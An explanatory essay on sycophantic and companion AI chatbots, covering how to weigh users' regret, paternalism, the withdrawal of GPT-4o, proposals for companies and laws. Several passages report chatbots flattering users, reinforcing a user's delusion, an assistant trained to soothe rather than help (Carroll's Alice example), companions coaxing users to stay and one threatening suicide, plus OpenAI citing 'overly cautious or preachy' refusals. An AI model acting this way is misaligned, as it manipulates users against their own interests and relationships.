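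Another approach is to judge the assistant's conduct instead of the user's tastes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences change too much to serve as the target, and that developers should hold an AI system to the standards of its role. A human assistant who ran down his employer's friends so that she would spend more time with him would be a bad assistant, even if she grew fond of him. This approach helps with flagrant cases, but less with a chatbot that was simply pleasant company every evening, because people disagree about what a good companion owes someone. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, list requirements that influence on people's values should meet, including accurate beliefs, safeguards against manipulation and endorsement on reflection. The last requirement brings back an earlier problem, since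 the chatbot may have influenced the user's reflection too.

### Can later regret settle it?

Regret is often informative, and because it comes from the user herself, it does not depend on anyone else's theory of a good life. The users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted recognised a loss by their own standards. The 19-year-old patient who decided that Noah had misled him about his medication also learned something true about how chatbots behave.

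The absence of regret is much weaker evidence. Brooks had no regrets while he believed in his formula. Suppose 20% of people in the teacher's position are worse off, a fifth of those come to regret it within a year, and nobody else does. If she has no regrets after a year, the chance that she is worse off has fallen only from 20% to about 17%.

Some influence changes what people want, so they don't regret the result. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. In training, the assistant has learned that people are more satisfied when it soothes their worries about their health than when it keeps encouraging them to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. This would have horrified her when she made the request, but she no longer has the wish that would make her object.

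Regret can also mislead, because people who leave a chatbot do not go back to being who they were before. A user who loses her chatbot because the company withdraws the model or her husband insists that she give it up may decide it was never any good simply because she cannot have it back. If she joins a support group, she may start telling her story the way other members tell theirs. These influences may bring her closer to the truth. But an observer who discounts a happy user's word because the chatbot shaped it should be ready to discount a regretful user's word for the influence of her new friends.

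Regret deserves the most weight when the person can point to something she did not know at the time and that would have mattered to her before she used the chatbot. Chad Nicholls had this kind of reason for regret when he learned that ChatGPT had made claims to Brooks very similar to those it had made to him. A woman who says only that she wasted a year gives a weaker reason, since people also say that about marriages that were good for them while they lasted.

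### The risk of a false alarm

If harm is rare, even a perceptive observer will often be wrong when she thinks a user is being harmed. Nobody knows what share of users are worse off for their AI relationships, but suppose it is 1%. Suppose also that she flags 80% of the users who are worse off and 5% of those who are not. Among 10,000 users, she would correctly flag 80 of the 100 who are worse off and wrongly flag about 495 of the other 9,900. About 14% of her 575 flags would be correct.

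A second sign helps a great deal if it is as strong as the first and independent of it. It would appear in 64 of the 80 harmed users and in only about 25 of the 495 others, so about 72% of users with both signs would be harmed. But an observer who waits for both signs would miss 36 of the 100 harmed users instead of 20.

Two signs are independent in the required sense if having one does not make the other more likely, either among users who are fine or among users who are harmed. Both signs can still be more common among harmed users. The signs that worry a family seldom meet this condition. Depression can make a woman sleep badly, drop her friends and talk to a chatbot at night, so relatives who notice all three may be counting one illness three times. The signs also influence each other. Once the teacher's daughter suspects the chatbot, a short phone call sounds cold to her. Her brother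 agrees that something is wrong, but he lives abroad and everything he knows came from her.

If half of the unharmed users who have the first sign also had the second, instead of 5%, and nothing else changed, about 248 unharmed users would have both signs, alongside the 64 harmed ones. The family would then be right only about 21% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for groups in which harm is more common.

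| Share of users who are worse off | One sign | Two independent signs | Two linked signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 21% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% | 57% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% | 86% |

The initial estimate of how likely harm is matters as much as the signs. A wife should start well above 1% if her husband talks to a chatbot for 14 hours a day and has stopped going to work. Frightening stories are not a reason for a daughter to start that high when her mother chats for an hour after dinner, because newspapers and support groups hear mainly about the relationships that went wrong.

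Real observers are probably much less accurate than the one in the example. Friends and relatives in the recording experiment would have judged sociability correctly only about 62% of the time. Seeing a sign that appeared in 62% of harmed users and 38% of the rest would raise a 1% chance of harm to only 1.6%. An observer who sees nothing wrong is also weak evidence that the user is unharmed, especially when the harm would mostly affect the user's thoughts and feelings.

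### What should count, and how strongly

The best reason to doubt a user's approval is that it depends on a false belief, because we can then doubt it without deciding whether her old or new preferences should count. The belief has to be one that somebody can check. If a man approves of his chatbot because he trusts it to judge his quarrels fairly, and it doesn't, he is mistaken by his own standards. But a woman who wrongly thinks her chatbot runs on a computer in California has no reason to like it less, because her approval doesn't depend on where it runs.

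A conflict with what the user wants now is nearly as strong a reason for doubt. If she says she wants to sleep more or see her sister, and the chatbot keeps getting in the way, an observer can take her word for what matters. Wishes she expressed two years ago count for less, since she may have changed her mind for good reasons.

Changing the user's routine can give fairly good evidence, particularly if she agrees to the change beforehand and writes down what she expects. She might spend a month without the chatbot, or accept a few lifts to the choir. If she is surprised by how much better she feels, that should count as a good reason to doubt her earlier judgment. But she has no comparison group, and a bad first week may only mean that she misses the chatbot.

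Dated facts such as bedtimes, bank statements and visits are moderate evidence. They show that something has changed, but seldom why, or whether the teacher minds. They are stronger evidence when they come from someone who didn't know about the chatbot, such as a choir leader who noticed in the spring that she seemed tired. Two such facts from separate sources are also stronger evidence than five from the same anxious daughter.

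A transcript gives good reason to distrust a chatbot's influence if it shows the chatbot disparaging the user's friends, lying to her or urging her to keep secrets, though she may have come through unharmed. Warmth and agreement alone are weak evidence of harm, because a supportive chatbot would also offer them to someone who was doing well. Trials on other people are even weaker evidence about one person. The average loss in the three-week study of sycophantic chatbots was small, so it should shift an observer's initial estimate of the likelihood of harm only slightly.

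Several things that alarm relatives should, by themselves, give almost no reason to doubt a user who says the relationship is good for her: that she loves the chatbot, gives it a name, defends it when they criticise it, or has different tastes from last year. All of these are probably common among users who are fine.

Some evidence should reduce doubt. An observer who would doubt a user more for having no friends to call must doubt her less if she has them. The same applies if she can say what she gives up for the relationship, or if she has reread old conversations, knows that chatbots flatter people, and still thinks the evenings are worth having. If the teacher turns down the lift, explains that the choir had bored her for years, and mentions that she is having lunch with her neighbour on Thursday, her daughter should probably believe her.

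## Is it wrong to override what the user prefers?

Suppose the conversation about the choir had gone differently. The teacher shows her daughter a year of chats in which the chatbot agreed every time the teacher called the choir tiring. The teacher is lonelier than she was last year, but she puts it down to her age and wants to carry on. The daughter has good reason to think the relationship with the chatbot is bad for her mother. She may still not be entitled to intervene, because adults are generally free to make choices that are bad for them, such as smoking or marrying the wrong person, and to ignore their children's advice.

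On the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's widely used definition, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, because whoever interferes thinks it will be good for that person. A paternalistic act can still be right, as many people think seat belt laws are. A husband who deletes his wife's chatbot out of jealousy is not being paternalistic, because he isn't acting for her good, and that makes what he does worse.

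Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), distinguished two kinds of paternalism. Soft paternalism allows interference only when a person's choice is not voluntary enough, for instance because they have misunderstood something. It also allows temporary interference to find out whether the choice is voluntary enough. Hard paternalism allows interference even when the choice is informed and voluntary. The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge that he does not know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that an officer could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the man knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross anyway, holding him back is hard paternalism.

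Allan Brooks was like the man who does not know about the bridge, because he mistakenly thought the fate of the world depended on his formula. The woman who stays up past 1 a.m. knows what she loses by talking that late, so stopping her would be hard paternalism. Feinberg also thought a choice has to be more fully voluntary when the possible harm is graver or harder to reverse. A slightly muddled decision may be voluntary enough if it means losing an hour's sleep, but may not be if it means stopping an antipsychotic.

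### Three ways of stepping in

The mildest case is a company that makes its chatbot less flattering for everyone. A baker who puts less sugar in his cakes does not restrict his customers' liberty, because he never owed them the old recipe and they can go to another bakery. Switching is harder for someone whose chatbot holds two years of her history, so for her the change comes closer to interference. Some users had asked for less flattery, and the company is giving them what they wanted. Part of the benefit also goes to other people, and protecting them is not paternalism. Flattery made participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues less willing to make amends, so when a man quarrels with his brother, a franker chatbot may help both of them.

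A company can also override a choice that a particular user has made. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed in September 2025 that the system might switch models mid-conversation when the topic became sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had selected. If the purpose was to protect the user, this was much more paternalistic than changing the model for everyone, because the company replaced an adult's choice while she was confiding in the chatbot.

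A company that contacts a user's relative takes away her control over who knows about her life. This can be paternalistic even though it doesn't stop her from doing anything, because Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers autonomy as well as liberty. Consent matters most. If she named her sister in advance as someone to alert, the company is following her instructions. If she has threatened to hurt somebody else, the alert protects that person. The alert is clearly paternalistic if she never agreed to it, endangers only herself, and finds out afterwards that her family knows.

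Overriding a child's preferences needs less defence than overriding an adult's, since few people think a 14-year-old should have the final say on everything. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), treated minors differently from other users. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. For users in general, he wrote only that the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might go to human reviewers.

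Taking away a relative's access usually meets all three conditions. If the daughter changes the password on her mother's account, she interferes with her mother's evenings, without permission and for her mother's good. If she only stops paying for a subscription she had been giving as a present, she is withdrawing a favour, and her mother can pay for it herself. If her mother had asked her to keep the tablet overnight, the daughter has consent, at least until her mother asks for it back at midnight. The daughter must then decide which request to follow.

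### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI overrode the preferences of many users at once on 7 August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT's menu. GPT-4o had been the standard model since its release on 13 May 2024. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, upvoted 10,000 times, by a user who said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Within days Altman promised to bring the model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying users.

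OpenAI did not reverse its second withdrawal of GPT-4o. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that it had restored GPT-4o after the first withdrawal because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth, and that newer models now had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Business and education customers kept it inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April.

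In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* that supporters were still campaigning under the hashtag #keep4o, eight months after the model was withdrawn. OpenAI still offered developers the earliest version but planned to stop on 23 October. One campaigner had proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that people could run it without the company. He compared this to asking for the finished dish without the recipe. Another supporter wrote that their persistence was not stubbornness, delusion or illness.

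Grief was a large part of the reaction. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described the model as a friend of the heart and wrote, "I cried all morning." But users also gave other reasons. Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag and found that people valued a relationship built up over time, but also thought the replacement was inadequate and the company's decisions were unreasonable. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), one user called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business" and described its removal without notice as a huge blow. Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

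These posts are poor evidence of how typical users felt, because people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. They also can't establish that GPT-4o was good for the people who missed it. But someone who had built her working methods around the model and lost income when it disappeared was worse off in an ordinary way she could document.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that theories of attachment support reading the protests as grief over a lost companion and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The warning may be right, and that would be a good reason not to let the number of protesters decide the matter. But what they say should still be considered, because a freelancer who is sad about losing the model can also be right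 that its replacement writes worse copy.

Whether the withdrawal was paternalistic depends on OpenAI's motives. In January, OpenAI said it was withdrawing GPT-4o because use was low and it wanted to concentrate on newer models. Companies often discontinue products for such reasons. But Wu notes that OpenAI had earlier listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. If concern about such reliance also influenced the decision, OpenAI was partly protecting users from something they wanted.

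### People with nobody else to turn to

An intervention can harm users whose alternatives to the AI are worse. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports when 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, would or would not ask a chatbot about health and relationships. One lesbian participant, who was wondering whether she might be non-binary, lived in a rural, religious area and said she would be much more comfortable asking "an unbiased, non-judging chatbot" than somebody nearby. Another participant had questions about sexuality and gender transition while still in the closet. A third, who had been suicidal, said that AI had suggested many ways to seek help.

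Most of these people were not choosing a chatbot over a loving family or a good therapist. One participant, who used AI because it was free, wrote, "I'd rather an actual therapist in all cases." Their situation resembles that of people with adaptive preferences, but she still wanted a therapist. Taking away the chatbot would have removed the option she had without getting her a therapist.

Some participants in a study by Hobbs and colleagues valued the agreeableness that worries researchers. One said that affirming material about identifying as a trans man could be slow and disheartening to find, and that some of what LGBTQ+ communities offered was transphobic. Others found chatbots "too pro-me" or compared them to a yes man. Of the 60 LGBTQ+ participants, 36 felt positive about using chatbots and 12 felt negative. Across 15 situations, the LGBTQ+ participants were about 8.5 percentage points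 less likely to have used a chatbot than the other participants, but the true gap could be close to zero because the comparison group had only 13 people. The study recruited through a website for paid online tasks and does not present its sample as representative.

The study gives a strong reason against contacting relatives without permission. A company might see a 19-year-old who talks to a chatbot every night, is often distressed and hides it from his parents. If he is hiding it because he is gay and they would throw him out, a well-meant message to them could leave him without a home. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the people who use AI to escape scrutiny also have the most to lose from disclosure.

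Users of companion apps defend their relationships in similar terms. Wu summarises interviews with 18 Replika users who found the relationship rewarding and good for their well-being, and who valued being accepted and not judged. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, cites research in which users of companion chatbots reported benefits to their social health while non-users predicted harm. Either group could be wrong, since people for whom a companion worked badly tend to leave, and non-users are guessing. Guingrich and Graziano found no clear evidence of either effect in a three-week Replika trial.

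### Who knows best?

Mill's main practical argument against paternalism was that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and care more about how their own lives go. He thought that when society interferes in someone's private conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

Mill was too optimistic about self-knowledge. Participants in the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots could not have known how the chatbot had affected their satisfaction with friends. But his argument still holds if whoever overrules users would be wrong more often than they are. In the earlier numerical example, an observer who acted on a single worrying sign would have interfered with about six unharmed people for every one she helped. A daughter who has read a year of her mother's chats can judge better, but she still has to guess how her mother would feel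 in a year without them.

The best reply to Mill applies more to companies than to relatives, because a company can run an A/B test that reveals an average loss no user could report. The company can respond by changing the version everybody gets, without knowing which users were harmed. The same result would be a poor basis for deciding which user's family to contact.

Mill also thought people should be free to live in odd ways, partly because nobody knows in advance which ways of living are good. Observers easily mistake unusual behavior for harmful behavior, even when it is a sensible precaution. Lange describes a user who knows that the company may change her companion at any time, so she saves records, compares versions and looks for alternatives. She may be responding reasonably to the risk of losing something she values, though her family might see her behavior as an obsession.

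An intervention is less prone to this mistake if it targets the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's way of life. A company can stop a chatbot from telling people that their friends are beneath them without deciding whether it is healthy to call a chatbot one's husband. Contacting the relatives of a user who does so, or locking her account, would require a judgement about her, and her unusual life would probably influence that judgement.

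### Treating adults as adults

Overruling a competent adult can wrong her even if she benefits. Suppose a friend secretly deletes the app from the teacher's tablet and tells her it has stopped working. The teacher goes back to the choir and enjoys it. When she finds out what her friend did, she may reasonably be angry even though she is enjoying the choir, because the decision was hers to make.

Altman has often appealed to this kind of respect. He wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI's internal phrase was "Treat our adult users like adults", which meant extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. In October, defending a plan to allow erotica for verified adults, he said the company was not "the elected moral police of the world", according to Futurism's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on OpenAI’s Foray Into Smut*. He said it would treat people in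 a mental health crisis differently, but would try to help other users achieve their long-term goals "without being paternalistic".

Whether a chatbot can serve a user's long-term goals without overruling the user depends on where those goals come from. If a woman has told the chatbot that she wants to be asleep by midnight, it can remind her at 11.30 without overruling her. If the company infers from her messages that she ought to want more sleep, the same reminder is based on the company's idea of what is good for her. It is still a very mild intrusion, since she can ignore it.

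Altman had described the harder case in August 2025, just after the first withdrawal of GPT-4o. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* quotes his concern about people who think they feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)". TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* reports his answer that treating adults like adults would sometimes include pushing back to make sure they were getting what they really wanted.

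This is also the best reply to the charge of disrespect. Someone who tells the man that his brother may have had a point treats him as able to hear it, whereas a flatterer assumes he can't. He remains free to reject the criticism. The reply works for frank answers but not for a secret change of model or a locked account, because he can't reject those. "What they really want" is also a risky standard, because people can use it to justify almost any interference.

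How a company overrules users can add to the insult. Wu reports that during the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff posted that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. A company with good reasons for retiring a model can still owe some courtesy to people who had told the model about their depression.

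Despite this principle, OpenAI shelved the erotic mode indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Waiting for evidence can be consistent with respecting adults, since they cannot make an informed choice about effects that nobody has measured. Adults who wanted the feature might answer that they were willing to take the risk.

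### Who gave the company the right?

A daughter who overrides her mother's wishes at least loves her, whereas a company has shareholders and lawyers to consider, and nobody elected it to look after people's friendships. OpenAI was facing lawsuits over users' mental health crises while it was deciding how warm its models should be. If it makes a chatbot colder to reduce its legal risk, the act is not paternalistic, because Dworkin's third condition requires that it be done for the user's own good. A user who lost a confidant this way would probably still be upset.

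A change can be good even if the motive for it is bad. A restaurant that cuts the salt in its soup because it fears a lawsuit still makes healthier soup. But motives affect which mistakes a company will make. A company that mainly fears lawsuits will tend to be too cautious, because refusals seldom lead to lawsuits. When OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o, it also promised to address "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", so it evidently thought its models had this fault.

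But companies may have a commercial motive to keep their AIs flattering. Knox and colleagues expect that measures of engagement could make sycophancy an enduring trait of AI companions, in which case reducing flattery would go against a company's short-term interest. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found little evidence that market forces or users' choice of model lead to flattery that distorts decisions more. Both could be right, because that study examined choices people made with an AI's advice, while Knox and colleagues are writing about companions, where flattery may sell better.

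A company needs no mandate to decide how its own product talks, just as a newspaper needs none to choose its tone. It needs a much better justification for passing on what someone said in confidence. Doctors may sometimes do this, but they work under rules they did not write and answer to bodies that can bar them from practising. No comparable body oversees chatbot companies, so a user who thinks a company was wrong to alert her parents may be able to appeal only to the company itself.

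### If no design is neutral

Defenders of intervention often point out that a chatbot has to have some conversational style. Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made this argument about a cafeteria, which has to put some food at the front of the counter, where it will sell better. Similarly, the warmth of the old version of ChatGPT came from earlier training decisions, so a company that leaves it alone is still influencing people.

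That is a good answer to someone who objects to any influence, but it justifies less than its defenders sometimes want. The cafeteria has to put some food first, but it does not have to remove the cake. Likewise, a company must choose how its chatbot talks to people who have never changed the settings, and it may as well choose with their well-being in mind. But that does not require it to take the warm version away from an adult who seeks it out and selects it. OpenAI's settings for warmth and enthusiasm show that a company can set a default and still offer a choice, though #keep4o users would reply that a warmth setting on a new model did not give them back the old one.

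People seem to accept gentle steering more readily than having decisions made for them. Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, asked 305 people about AI assistants in 23 everyday situations. They broadly accepted "soft paternalism", which here probably means mild help rather than what Feinberg meant by the term. They consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, but did not always see such actions as reducing their autonomy. If people can lose control without noticing, their acceptance of an assistant is weak evidence that they are still in control.

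### Is a flattered preference voluntary?

The soft paternalist can go further and argue that if a chatbot has spent a year flattering the teacher, her wish to keep talking to it may not be fully voluntary. Overriding that wish would then be like stopping the man at the bridge, and the objections about respect would be much weaker.

This is right about the man who trusts his chatbot's verdicts on his brother, because he is mistaken about what he is choosing, like the man at the bridge. But a woman who knowingly turns to a chatbot for comfort has made no such mistake. Her choice is voluntary even though flattery is pleasant, just as people voluntarily keep friends whose charm they enjoy.

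Even for the man with the brother, soft paternalism allows only a limited response. Mill's officer may hold someone back long enough to tell him about the bridge, but then has to let him go. The equivalent here is to tell the man how often the chatbot sides with people who are in the wrong, or to show him the other side of the quarrel. Warnings about sycophancy did not stop chatbots from swaying people, so telling him may not be enough. A soft paternalist could conclude that his choice is still not voluntary and keep interfering. But if no amount of information can make his choice count, soft paternalism has become hard paternalism.

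To avoid this, a soft paternalist must say in advance what would count as a voluntary choice. A reasonable test for the teacher would be whether she can fairly describe the evidence against the chatbot and has spent some time without it. If she passes and still wants her evenings with the chatbot back, her preference should stand, even if flattery influenced it. Feinberg's sliding scale would justify a stricter test for a choice with more serious consequences, such as stopping medication.

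### Three proposals for companies

Writers have suggested several standards for companies to follow that fall between leaving users alone and overruling them. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) proposes treating a chatbot as a fiduciary, someone who, like a doctor or lawyer, has a legal duty to act in another person's best interests. The duty could fall on the company, so the proposal does not depend on software being capable of loyalty. The chatbot would not prolong conversations at the expense of the user's mental health. It would also disclose conflicts of interest and keep confidences except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation.

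Erickson knows that this could turn into nagging. Someone who asks for the best vape should get an answer, perhaps with a warning, because a fiduciary is an adviser and not a moral authority. A chatbot would refuse outright only in egregious cases, which Erickson would identify by considering how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects only the user. But Erickson's examples of fiduciaries include both lawyers, who advise clients and then largely do what the clients decide, and guardians, who make decisions for children. For adults, the comparison with lawyers seems better.

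*Positive Alignment*, by Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues, argues that AI systems should actively support people's flourishing as well as avoid harm. The paper warns that this could become paternalism if a system has hidden values, steers people towards a narrow set of goals and justifies doing so as kindness. To guard against this, it distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to help her live up to her own longer-term aims, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines those aims for her. Under its proposal, people who just want a system that follows instructions could have one.

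This avoids most of the objections about respect, because guidance that a person has authorised does not meet Dworkin's second condition. The weakness is that users may choose at a bad time. A user who has spent a year with a flattering chatbot may choose more flattery, and a new user may not yet know what she wants. Noshin and colleagues suggest repeatedly asking users about their preferences during the first weeks, and having the chatbot point out when a request conflicts with what they said earlier. They want users to start and control any limits, although they also describe users who could not recognise their own dependency and so would have little reason to set one.

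Lange's argument starts from the power the company holds, regardless of how it uses that power. The company decides how the companion behaves, can change that behaviour overnight, and can put a different model behind the same name and history. In a friendship between people, each person's behaviour comes from that person, and no outsider can rewrite it or replace one of the friends while the friendship continues. In February 2023, for example, the maker of Replika removed sexual role-play, and users came back to companions they described as cold or "a different person". They could complain to the companion, but the company had made the decision.

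Lange compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and supplies the words Christian uses to court Roxane. Even if Roxane knew, she could not hold Christian responsible for Cyrano's words, and speaking to Christian would not be speaking to Cyrano. In Lange's view, a company does wrong when it designs a product to encourage the trust and commitment of a personal relationship while keeping this power over it. The wrong remains even when other considerations outweigh it. This objection applies more weakly to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose makers did not design them as companions but can foresee that people will use them that way.

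Lange answers the objection that everyone knows a chatbot is a product by arguing that a design built around memory, warmth and personal attention creates expectations of commitment whatever the user believes. Lange compares this to a financial adviser who has spent months winning a client's trust and cannot escape her obligations with a line in the contract. The argument is less convincing for a user who says that she enjoys the conversations, expects the company to change things, and would not much mind if it did, because it is hard to say which of her expectations the company would have betrayed.

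Lange proposes that companies avoid implying commitments they won't keep, submit important changes to independent review, and give users notice and a period in which to opt out. These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. A companion that ran on the user's own computer, under the user's control, would remove it. The campaigner who asked for GPT-4o's weights wanted something close to this.

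The proposals differ most clearly when applied to the same person. Suppose the company behind the teacher's chatbot plans to make it franker, so that it asks what she used to enjoy about the choir instead of agreeing that it was tiring. None of the three works discusses a case quite like hers, but their principles imply roughly these answers.

| What might happen | Erickson's fiduciary | *Positive Alignment* | Lange |
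|---|---|---|---|
| The company makes the chatbot franker | Permitted, and required if the flattery keeps her talking at her own expense | Permitted if she authorises it and the aims are hers | Permitted with notice, review and time to opt out |
| She asks to keep the agreeable version | Probably permitted, with honest advice about the drawbacks | Permitted, since she may choose a system that just follows instructions | Permitted for a transition, and for longer if the company implied it would last |
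| The company tells her daughter about the chats | Forbidden without her permission, as nothing extraordinary has happened | Permitted only if she has chosen it | Hard to justify, because she confided on different terms |

Lange's argument is the only one of the three that would clearly count against an overnight change even if the change did the teacher good. The fiduciary standard is the only one that could require the company to act when she has asked for nothing, so it offers the most protection against a harm she hasn't noticed. It also leaves the most room for the company to misjudge her interests. The company could combine all three approaches by making frankness the default, announcing the change in advance and letting her turn the agreeableness back up.

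All three proposals are about companies, so they don't change the daughter's situation. She can show her mother the pattern in the chats, offer the lift and suggest a month without the tablet. If her mother understands what she is told and still says no, taking the tablet away would be hard paternalism, and a loss of the size measured in the trials would not come close to justifying it.

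## Which interventions are available, and what does each cost?

The daughter has several options short of taking the tablet away, and companies, doctors and governments have others. The table lists the main ones, starting with those that interfere least with what the user wants.

| Intervention | Who decides | Evidence it needs | Cost of a mistake | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Anyone who has it to give | Only that it is true | Annoyance or needless worry | Mostly |
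| Break reminders | Company or legislature | Time spent in the app | An interruption at a bad moment | Yes |
| Less flattering default | Company or legislature | An average benefit in trials | Less comfort for people it suited | Yes, if a warmer setting remains |
| Alert to a contact the user chose | The user first, then the company | Signs of the danger the user agreed to | Embarrassment, a strained friendship | No, the contact now knows |
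| Contact without consent | Company or legislature | Strong signs of imminent danger | Violence, loss of a home, lost trust | No |
| Restricted access | Company, parent or legislature | For an adult, serious harm that milder steps have not stopped | Loss of someone's main support | Access can return, a deleted companion may not |
| Compulsory treatment | Clinicians and courts | A mental disorder and a serious risk | Lost liberty, work and trust in doctors | Only partly |

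The order is approximate, since locking an app for an hour is milder than telling a violent husband that his wife has talked about suicide. Everyone can receive information, reminders and a franker default, so nobody has to work out which users the chatbot is harming. Alerts and compulsory treatment require somebody to judge a particular person.

### Information and reminders

Some users want to leave and only need the chatbot to let them. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions often coaxed them into staying, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. China's measures on human-like AI services require providers to offer an easy way out and forbid them from prolonging the conversation to stop someone leaving. The law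 firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), gives the full text. This rule takes nothing away from users, but it does not help those who are happy to stay.

General information seems to have little effect on them either. In the experiment on warning labels, even warnings about sycophancy did not stop the chatbot from swaying people. A warning about something happening in the conversation might work better. Chen and Hiniker cite Facebook Messenger, which can warn a user that a chat with a new contact resembles a common scam and suggest blocking the account. A chatbot could show the man how it would have answered if his brother had described the quarrel.

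Most legal reminders are much less specific. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). China's measures require a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. If the woman who stays up past 1 a.m. starts talking at 11 p.m., the Chinese reminder would reach her at 1, while New York's would come at 2 and contain only what she already knows. Allan Brooks, at 14 hours a day, could have received seven Chinese reminders daily, but none would have given him a reason to doubt his formula.

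A referral to a crisis line, such as the number ChatGPT gave Sophie Rottenberg, is also information. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that all the state companion laws passed in the first half of 2026 require a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Some evidence suggests that crisis lines help. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) cites a study in which youth suicide deaths were 11% below projections after the launch of 988, the American crisis line. Other changes may have contributed to the difference, and the study does not show how many people call because a chatbot suggests it.

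### A less flattering default

There is better evidence for a franker default than for reminders. In the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots, people with the neutral version ended up more satisfied with their social lives. The gain was small, but a company could change the default for millions of people without identifying any of them. Many would experience the change as a loss, because the sycophantic version had made people feel better after each conversation. Everyone in the trial also started with an unfamiliar chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a chatbot that someone has had as a companion for two years suddenly becomes franker.

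China's measures prohibit providers from catering to users, whether adults or children, so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage the users' real relationships. An inspector could find excessive flattery in a transcript, but would need to look outside the chat for the damaged relationships. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) notes that the safety assessment providers must file has no separate category for emotional dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that fines are capped at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000. The authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is a much greater threat to a large company.

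California's new rule on chatbot flattery applies only to children. Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. From 1 July 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from praising a child out of proportion to the context, claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. A lonely 15-year-old may like all of these, so the law will sometimes go against what a child wants. It changes the chatbot's behavior without requiring anyone to report the child.

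### A contact chosen in advance

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) announced an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate one other adult, such as a friend or relative, in the settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. The feature is inactive until they do, and if they decline, the user can ask someone else.

Nothing more happens unless OpenAI's automated systems detect messages about self-harm that suggest the user could be in real danger. ChatGPT then tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out to the contact first, and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, and OpenAI alerts the contact only if they also think the concern may be serious. The company aims to finish the review in under an hour.

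The alert arrives by email, by text message or in the app. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on handling the conversation. It contains no transcript or details of the chat. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

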